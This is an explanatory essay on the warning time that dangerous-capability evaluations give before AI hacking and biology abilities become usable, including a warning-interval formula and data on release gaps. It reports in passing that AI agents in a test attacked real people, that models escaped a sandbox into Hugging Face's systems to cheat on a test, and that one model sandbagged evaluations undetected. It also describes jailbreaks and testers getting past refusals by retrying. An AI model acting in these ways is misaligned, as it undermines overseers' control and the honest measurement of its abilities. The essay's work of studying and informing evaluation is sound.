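# How much warning capability evaluations give before dangerous AI abilities are usable

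## What capability evaluations are and why their timing matters

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, chiefly in hacking and biology. Specialists call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations, and part of their purpose is to give warning. For example, a laboratory might find that its newest model can write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other people's software to take control of it. People who run hospital networks or maintain web browsers then have roughly until criminals can do the same with AI to put protection in place.

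On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice about an unreleased model called Astra. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in coding and hacking, and the night before, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level above any its earlier models had reached. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model did reach that level. It released Astra on 3 September.

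A test result is a useful warning only if it comes early enough to act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Testing a model before its release is an attempt to get some of the evidence early.

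### Who runs the tests and what they ask

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle to a particular harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. Much depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for an amateur without centrifuges, but it might do rather more for a state that already has a nuclear industry. Evaluators therefore have to specify the harm, the actor and what that actor could do without the model, and then measure what the model adds.

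Developers run the first tests because they have the model before anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before public release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length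 of the software tasks that AI models can finish on their own.

The institutes also examine models from companies in other countries. AISI and CAISI jointly tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 writes exploits, and published the result in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

This testing can be interrupted. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had taken action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

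### The main kinds of test

Many cyber tests are short and self-contained. In the "capture the flag" format, the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades these tasks by the human expertise they require. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them: 18 that a technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for people with three to ten years, and 8 for people with more than ten. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at such tasks.

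Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that older tests of exploit writing typically required a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw exists but not that an attacker could use it to do harm. They describe a newer test, ExploitBench, which consists of 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The test breaks exploit writing down into 16 abilities, the highest of which amounts to running any code the attacker likes, and software checks each one without a human judge.

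Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the benchmark uses old flaws, the answers may have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Security experts also had the model look for vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown ones in both and turned them into working attacks. This is stronger evidence because those answers could not have been in the training data.

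A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, and the model pays no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. Success there is therefore evidence about attacks on small, weakly defended companies, but not about attacks on better defended ones. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, AISI reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

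In biology, the easiest test to run is a set of questions. AI models now outperform PhD-level experts on AISI's biology and chemistry questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. Studies often called uplift trials test practical help more directly, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. CSIS reports two with quite different results. In one, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with the model.) In the other, 153 participants attempted the work by hand in a laboratory, and AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many completed its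 several stages.

### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to decide what should follow from an evaluation score. These are levels of ability, described in advance, that are meant to trigger protective measures when a model reaches them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls them tripwires and gives the general form of the commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays release or further development if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published the first relatively detailed versions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that issued or updated such a framework in 2025.

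A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for example, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when a person supplies only the general goal. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, High, and first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

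Wording of this kind leaves open how to test for the capability. Karnofsky worried in 2024 that most existing tests were much easier than causing the harm they stood for. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but once models begin to pass, the test gives neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He proposes defining "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon.

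Developers have since run into this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Similarly, OpenAI said in its notice of 7 August that it could not exclude the Critical level, and it needed more than three further weeks to conclude that Astra had reached it. Anyone who relies on these announcements has to decide whether to act when a developer first reports doubt or wait for confirmation.

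Some AI developers' safety frameworks include early warnings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" set below the dangerous capability level. The alert is meant to trigger when a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. How well this works depends on how accurately the developer predicts the speed of progress between rounds.

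### Safeguards, closed models and open weights

A model that crosses a threshold does not necessarily give criminals a usable ability, because developers add safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, use separate programs to screen its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. These safeguards can fail. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards on every system that AISI had tested by late 2025 could still be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

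Most of these protections work only while the developer controls access to the model. Users reach a closed model through an interface that the developer can monitor or shut off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, and then run or modify it. This gives users privacy and safety researchers freedom, among other benefits, but it also means that the developer can no longer watch for misuse or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo its refusal training fairly easily. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

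Open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed models in hacking, and AISI has measured the gap in months. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", because defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before similar ability becomes available without safeguards.

### Scaffolds, elicitation and time horizon

How capable a model appears also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. They can use better prompts, more computation, further training or a better scaffold. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through many steps. Better elicitation can turn failure into success. Apart from Mythos Preview, only one model on ExploitBench's scoreboard managed to run code of its own choosing. It did so in 2 of the 41 cases, and only with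 a proprietary scaffold. If testers elicit less ability than an attacker later does, their results understate the danger.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade the monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing.

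Many studies express ability as a time horizon. Testers collect tasks, establish how long a skilled human needs for each, and work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AISI often uses a stricter success rate of 80%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

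The same work shows how elicitation affects the results. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

Time horizons are useful mainly for tracking how fast capabilities improve, and estimates of that speed have changed quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two models that followed in the spring were well above even that trend. If an alert threshold had included a margin based on the November figure, that margin would have lasted little more than half as long as expected.

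### The dates in a model's life

"How long before a criminal can do the same?" has no single starting point and no single end. Seven dates matter, and they usually come in roughly this order:

1. Training ends. The date is less sharp than it sounds, since work on later versions continues. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, a few days before it released the first.
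2. The company learns the test results. With Astra, this was 6 August at the latest.
3. People outside the company learn them. The public heard about Astra on 7 August. Government testers with early access may know sooner, and most defenders find out with everyone else.
4. Restricted release, when the developer gives the model to selected organisations. Anthropic did this for defenders in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, under the name *Project Glasswing* (2026).
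5. General release, when ordinary customers get access. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, so the general release of a model need not be the general release of all its abilities.
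6. An open-weight model reaches the same level, and the ability becomes available to people whom no developer can monitor or cut off.
7. Someone first uses the ability to do harm. This is the hardest date to establish, because attackers have little reason to disclose their tools.

The last date can come much earlier in the list. Criminals who can get round a closed model's safeguards do not have to wait for open weights. Bengio and colleagues report that security analyses by AI companies already indicate that malicious actors and state-linked groups use AI tools in their cyber operations. Models can also cause harm without a criminal using them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat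 on the test.

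## Defining and calculating the warning interval

The warning interval is the time from the day people who can respond to an ability learn that it exists to the day the actors they worry about can use it. The interval is negative if those actors can use it first.

The length of the warning interval depends on what the warning is about. Commey (2026) records in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. NIST published the joint British and American assessment on 23 July, four days before people could run the model on their own machines but a week after they could use it through Moonshot's service. Both figures concern a single model. Closed models had led in hacking throughout, so defenders could have learned of similar abilities earlier, and a hospital has to fix the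 same vulnerability whichever model finds it. It therefore makes more sense to measure the interval from when people first learn that any model has the ability.

### Who hears the warning and whose use they fear

Outside testers may learn of an ability before the public does, but how much earlier depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes arrangements ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. Testers with 20 business days may know about an ability almost a month before release, but this helps defenders only if the testers are allowed to tell them.

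A public announcement reaches the most defenders, but it also reaches competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a danger while a rival decides whether to speed up its research. The rival learns from the warning that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier. The warning also suggests that the laboratory is further ahead than the rival thought, which makes catching up more valuable. If the value of catching up is high enough, some warnings lead the rival to accelerate. Laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose from this, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. Adding a confidential channel can make each public warning less likely to set off a race.

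This argument is theoretical. Ding illustrates it with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview but acknowledges that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. If the effect is real, a warning can shorten the interval it opens, because a rival releases its model sooner.

The end of the interval depends on the attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares how twelve developers' safety policies describe attackers. For hacking, Amazon's policy describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding, while Google DeepMind's mentions well-resourced state actors. The start-up Magic is more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Five of the twelve policies describe no particular attacker for hacking. Zhang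 argues that a test cannot be realistic until its designers specify the attacker, since even the number of attempts to allow the model depends on the attacker's time and money.

Attackers also differ in how they obtain models. A state agency might steal the weights of a closed model, and an organised criminal group might buy access through an intermediary. A novice probably has to wait for a model that is cheap and simple to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, so its published weights were of little use to an amateur with a laptop.

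### The formula

Five quantities, all in months, are enough for a basic calculation:

- *g*, the training-to-release gap, runs from the end of a closed model's training to its release.
- *L*, the open-weight lag, runs from that release to the release of an open-weight model with the same test scores.
- *d* is the delay from the end of training to the day when the people in question know the test result.
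- *e* is the elicitation shortfall, converted into months of AI progress.
- *u* is the time an attacker needs to get from having a model to using the ability in practice.

*L* is measured to the date the weights are published. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a closed model from June with a model that appeared online in October and became available for download in November. The lag is therefore about five months rather than four.

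Time zero is the day training ends. The people in question learn the result at *d*. The developer releases the closed model at *g*, and an open-weight model with equal scores follows at *g* + *L*. If the testers had drawn out everything the closed model could do, the ability would become free to download at *g* + *L*.

Suppose, however, that the testers fell short. With better elicitation, a closed model from *e* months earlier would already have shown the dangerous ability, and nobody noticed. The open-weight model that matches this earlier one also arrives *e* months sooner, at *g* + *L* − *e*. An attacker who is good at elicitation can start from there, and needs another *u* months to put the ability to use. Subtracting the date of the warning gives the interval:

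**W = g + L − d − e + u**

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* = 3, *L* = 5, *d* = 1, *e* = 4 and *u* = 2, all in months, and that training ends on 1 January. The company knows the test result on 1 February and releases the model on 1 April. An open-weight model with equal scores appears on 1 September, but attackers can get the dangerous ability out of a lower-scoring one that appears on 1 May. They are ready to use it on 1 July, five months after the company knew the test result, so the warning interval is five months.

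If *e* = 10 and the other values are unchanged, the open-weight model that is good enough came out on 1 November of the previous year, before the new model had finished training. Attackers are ready on 1 January, and the company learns of the ability a month later, so the warning interval is −1 month.

The table shows how the result changes with the audience and the attacker. All values are invented, and any not mentioned are the same as in the five-month example.

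| Case | Changed values | W in months |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows; attackers download open weights | none | 5 |
| Tests fall much further short | e = 10 | −1 |
| A government institute learns a month after the company | d = 2 | 4 |
| The public learns on the day of release | d = 3 | 3 |
| Attackers use the closed models themselves | L = 0 | 0 |
| A state steals each model as its training ends | g = 0, L = 0 | −3 |

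When the public learns on release day, *d* equals *g* and the two cancel out. So if a developer holds a model back for half a year without telling anyone, only the developer gains time.

The formula assumes that progress is steady, so that open-weight models trail the earlier closed model by the same *L* as they trail the later one. It also assumes that attackers are better at elicitation than testers were. If attackers are no better, *e* is zero for them and the formula gives nine months for the first case in the table.

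Evaluators can convert an elicitation shortfall into months in two ways. They can find a later model that reaches the improved score without the extra elicitation and count the months between the two release dates, much as AISI does when it compares open and closed models. Or they can use a doubling time. If better elicitation multiplies a model's time horizon by *k*, and horizons double every *D* months, the shortfall in months is *e* = *D* × log₂ *k*. For example, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on hacking tasks, reports that a larger token budget raised one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or 1.76 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the improvement is worth about 10 months of progress. At the slower rate of one doubling every 9.8 months, which the same summary gives for the whole period since 2019, it would be worth about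 17 months, so the accuracy of *e* depends on the accuracy of the trend.

### When attackers have several routes

For an attacker who uses the closed model itself, *L* = 0 and the formula reduces to *g* − *d* − *e* + *u*. Safeguards then matter a great deal, because *u* includes the time needed to get around them. An attacker who never gets around them doesn't gain the ability this way, and one who does may lose it again if the developer closes the account.

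In practice an attacker will take whichever route opens first. Commey models this by giving each route a constant chance of success per unit of time and adding the chances together. If a criminal group has three independent routes (theft, a resold account and a foreign open-weight release) that would each take 12 months on average, the first opens after an average of four months. A forecast based on any single route will therefore usually overestimate the warning interval. Commey concedes that independence is a strong assumption, since one event can change several routes at once.

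The same reasoning, applied to defenders, gives an argument against withholding models. Small organisations have few ways to get a restricted model, and they do not steal weights. In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This does not settle whether to release a model, because open release also equips opportunistic attackers who had no other route.

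### Adaptation buffers and preparation time

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes an "adaptation buffer", which is similar to the warning interval but has different start and end points. It starts when there is a clear forecast that a capability is coming and ends when the capability is widely available. The buffer can start earlier than the warning interval because the forecast may come before any model has the ability. It also ends earlier because it leaves out *u*, the time an attacker needs to put a model to use. If the forecast comes *f* months before the test result, the buffer lasts *f* + *W* − *u*. With the invented numbers from the first example and a forecast six months ahead, that is nine months.

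Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the best models at any time, whatever they can do. These take ever more computing power to train, so a government can hope to keep track of the few companies involved. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. Once one model has reached that level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner writes that something that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip at home only a couple of years later.

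Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a fixed-capability problem. Toner therefore rejects the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely by tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards. She compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land. She supports restriction as a way to delay the end of the buffer, and better forecasts can make it start earlier. But the buffer will still end, so society has to use the time to make attacks less damaging.

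One reply is that the frontier is what matters, because defenders will always have newer models than attackers. Toner accepts that this works to some extent in some cases. She also concedes that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a technique (a large *e* in the formula) that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

AISI's "preparation time" is narrower because it includes only *L*, which AISI put at four to seven months in July 2026. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry gives a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Preparation time equals the public's warning interval only if the public learns of the ability on release day and the time attackers need to put a model to use exactly offsets the elicitation shortfall. In the invented example, *L* is five months, but the public has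 only three months of warning.

### Warning from precursor abilities

Developers' early-warning tests are meant to signal a dangerous ability before any model has it. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, Google DeepMind aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute measures training computation and also counts improvements in algorithms. The alert had to leave a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber time horizon grows by more than half in three months, so the buffer would have to cover at least that much growth. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it updated in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

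Early warnings depend on precursors, lesser abilities that appear on the way to the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what developers must assume when they rely on a precursor. The first assumption is that the precursor is necessary, so that no model can acquire the dangerous ability without it. Developers must also assume that their tests would detect the precursor, and that enough training separates it from the dangerous ability for at least one round of tests to take place between the two. They must also track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms, and predict the effect correctly.

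Barnett and Thiergart expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they know of no method for showing in general that one ability must come before another, or how far apart the two will be.

A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), describes how the method could fail. If the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is narrower than expected, the dangerous ability can emerge between two scheduled tests. The two can also appear together because one underlying change produced both. A better elicitation method could bring out both in a model that has already passed its tests, without further training.

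Since then, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) has provided some evidence that precursors can work, from experiments on small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. When an ability had a known precursor inside the network, the researchers could predict when it would emerge about 15% of the training run in advance. Over 80 runs, the ability appeared after about 1.19 times as much training as the precursor. The signal also gave no false alarms in 33 runs designed so that the ability would not emerge. However, a simpler version of the signal failed in all ten runs where the precursor was itself useful for the task.

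The study does not establish that its findings apply to frontier models. To use the method on such a model, a developer would first have to know which internal change comes before a dangerous ability, such as writing exploits. Even then, a signal that appeared earlier by 15% of a 100-day training run would add only about two weeks of warning.

### How often tests miss a threshold

Tests can also detect an ability late, or never. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. The model places all dangers on one scale of severity, with tests at points along it. The AI system's true level on the scale rises over time. Tests above that level never produce false alarms, and tests below it detect the ability only some of the time. The evaluators' estimate is the most severe ability that any test has detected, so it can be too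 low but never too high.

How good the tests are at a given severity is their sensitivity. If the sensitivity has a constant value *k*, and the system has passed a danger threshold by a distance *x*, the probability that the evaluators have noticed is

**1 − exp(−k × x)**

Where sensitivity varies, the total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level replaces *k* × *x*. The main measure of delay is the lag, the number of steps of AI progress between crossing the threshold and detecting the crossing. Bova and colleagues also measure bias, the average distance between the estimate and the truth.

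The paper's basic example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and the system gains one unit per step. It compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive set has an average lag of 0.5 steps and the less sensitive set 1.5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. With those values, the more sensitive tests have an 86% chance of catching the crossing within one step, against 39% for the less sensitive ones. The less sensitive tests miss it altogether in just under 10% of cases.

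Bova and colleagues then let testing thin out above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the money to build harder tests. The better set still misses the crossing about 10% of the time, but the weaker set now misses it 40% of the time. If testing thins out below the threshold, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The average lag counts only the crossings that the tests eventually detect, so it can fall even as the tests get worse. When there is less testing, the weaker set's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the slowest detections become misses and drop out of the average. An evaluator who looked only at past successes would wrongly conclude that the tests had improved.

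This lag acts like *e* in the formula for the warning interval, because some earlier model already had the ability and the tests did not show it. If one step takes four months (an invented figure), a lag of 0.5 steps is two months and a lag of 1.5 steps is six. With the other invented values unchanged, the warning interval is seven months with the better tests and three with the weaker ones.

Bova and colleagues chose their inputs to illustrate the model, so the percentages are not estimates of how well real tests work. When they looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, they found it hard to work out the sensitivities. Real tests also produce false alarms, which affect timing because they give people a reason to doubt true warnings. One obstacle the paper lists is motivated reasoning, in which a company close to a deadline dismisses an early warning as a false positive.

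The practical advice seems sound even without exact numbers. Evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current level of ability and much harder ones. The easier tests alone will become uninformative as models improve, and tests only around a distant threshold will not show the trend leading up to it.

### The argument that evaluations give useful warning

With these pieces in place, the case for relying on evaluations comes down to five premises:

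1. Developers test a model, and tell people who can act, before outsiders can use it.
2. The tests find what the model can do.
3. Other developers, above all those that publish weights, do not catch up soon.
4. An ability measured in a test is not yet one that an attacker can use.
5. The time left is longer than the response time, the time defenders need to put protection in place.

The first four do not all have to hold fully, because they correspond to terms in a sum. A long open-weight lag, for example, can make up for mediocre elicitation. Two failures are harder to offset. If the tests never detect the ability, there is no warning, and if the time left is shorter than the response time, the warning comes too late for full protection.

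Leading developers commonly test models before release, but outsiders can sometimes get hold of a model before it is released. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could steal the weights of frontier models. Models can also do damage before evaluators have finished, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bova and colleagues also expect companies that gain from releasing first to keep their evaluations short.

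The most disputed premise is that tests find what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart break it down into three assumptions: that evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real tasks, and that the evaluators have elicited its full ability. They think these assumptions may be justifiable for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify the last two for harm that an AI system might cause on its own initiative. A model that passes a test can do at least that much, but failing is only weak evidence that it can't. They point to a benchmark on which one model's score rose from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold.

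They also explain that, for misuse, the premise holds only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. This is realistic if evaluators have advantages such as models without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune them. Evaluators with those advantages can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a state. Once the weights are public, attackers have the same advantages.

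Barnett and Thiergart conclude that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and should halt development where the justification is inadequate. They believe that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of this rule might stop most frontier development. But much of their criticism concerns the claim that a model is safe because it failed a test. A warning system requires weaker assumptions because it relies on passed tests, which are reliable evidence of ability. When tests miss an ability, the warning often comes later, and the delay depends on how much the tests underestimate the model.

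The premise that others will not catch up soon is based on the measured lag of several months, and it holds only for attackers who have no quicker route. The step from test to use also varies between attackers. An attack involves choosing a target, getting in, staying in and avoiding detection, and Commey notes that benchmark performance covers only the start of this process. A professional criminal group may already be able to do the rest, in which case *u* is close to zero.

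Finally, defenders have to be able to use the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats this as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. Releasing a model to everyone gives it to the defender and the attacker at the same time, while releasing nothing leaves both a generation behind. Giving the defender early access puts them a generation ahead of the attacker for a while. By this reasoning, five months' warning is more useful to a defender who has the new model than to one who has only read about it.

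A defender who plans for the average warning will also sometimes be too late, even if the average response is shorter. Commey calculates the probability that defenders finish before attackers obtain a substitute. If defenders complete the work at a rate *m* and attackers succeed at a rate *a*, and nothing else ends the window, the probability is *m* / (*m* + *a*). With the paper's illustrative values, defenders need about five months on average and attackers more than twelve, yet the attackers come first in more than a quarter of cases. This share assumes that both times vary widely, and it would be smaller if they were more predictable.

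## The time between the end of training and release

The training-to-release gap, *g*, largely determines whether developers can test a model and warn others before outsiders use it. Developers rarely publish the dates needed to calculate *g*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their unreleased models, found so little public information that it could discuss only a handful of cases.

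### Documented gaps

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company reported spending six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. The gap was longer for Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, which OpenAI completed in late 2022 and made public in early 2024, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

Gaps seem to have become shorter since then. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) contrasts GPT-4's six months with the three weeks that METR, an outside tester, had for GPT-5 in 2025. The two figures measure different things, because the three weeks cover only METR's access and OpenAI may have tested the model for longer itself.

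The table gives the earliest date on which the company or its testers are known to have had each model or its test results.

| Model | Earliest documented date | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: end of training | March 2023 | 6–7 months |
| GPT-5 | July 2025: METR has access | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026: early version in tests | 5 February 2026 | 1–5 weeks |
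| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: early version in internal use | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 6 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026: test results known | 3 September 2026 | 4 weeks |

Only the GPT-4 row starts from the end of training. In the other rows, the true gap is longer than the table shows if testers had a finished model, and may be shorter if they had an early version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says employees received the "first early version" on 24 February, so training probably ended later, which would make *g* less than six weeks.

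The release date can be ambiguous too. Mythos Preview went only to selected organisations in April. Ordinary customers got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's employees had first used the early version of Mythos Preview. But Fable 5 is a different model, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as an update of Mythos Preview that does not respond to requests about security or biology. So even in June, the general public did not get the hacking ability that had worried Anthropic in the spring.

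*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that companies may also keep a model to themselves permanently. Without a release, *g* can't be measured, and a rule that requires tests before release never applies.

### How long testers have

A company can start testing before training ends because training produces usable versions along the way. During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, it arranged a 24-hour review before letting employees use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Assessing how much the model could help an attacker was a separate, longer task.

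Outside testers usually get much less time than the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a paper from January 2026, reports that outside testers had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though AISI and the research group Apollo Research had slightly less with Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, which is also less than 20 business days.

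According to the paper, testers with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, run public benchmarks and use tools they already have. This is often enough to find obvious vulnerabilities and to judge roughly whether a model is near a capability threshold. They usually cannot design new tests, build a scaffold suited to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Their elicitation may therefore be shallow, and they have little confidence in a reassuring result.

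With 20 business days or more, testers can do all of this and repeat each test often enough to separate a real ability from luck. According to the paper, they should therefore find more hidden abilities. However, the developer has to assign staff to support them and may have to postpone the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, in which case the testers will have examined a different version from the one released.

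These conclusions come from published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. The paper includes no experiment comparing what testers find in a week with what they find in a month, so it cannot show how much a fourth week would add. It also assumes a fixed number of testers, so that longer access means more hours of expert work. A larger team could partly make up for shorter access, but it could not speed up a test in which an agent has to run for days.

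What testers can learn also depends on the kind of access they have. Most outside testers can only send a model requests and read its answers. If they could also fine-tune it, they would get a more reliable upper limit on its abilities, because fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that prompts do not. Testers with no access before release are in the worst position, because they must use the commercial product, whose safeguards hide some of the model's abilities and whose usage limits may allow too few runs for a statistically meaningful result.

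A short gap can therefore shorten the warning interval in two ways. If a developer brings a release forward by three weeks, attackers who use the released model can start three weeks sooner. Testers also have less time for elicitation, so the elicitation shortfall, *e*, may grow.

### Why a longer gap does not always mean more warning

The company's employees are already using the model while testers work. Delaney and colleagues write that companies typically run their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release. Employees may have access to versions without the usual safeguards, and one of them could misuse such a version or steal the weights, perhaps working with a foreign government or a criminal organisation. For an attacker inside the company, *g* is zero. Outsiders could try to steal the weights too, but Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is no easier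 to steal than a released one, and possibly harder.

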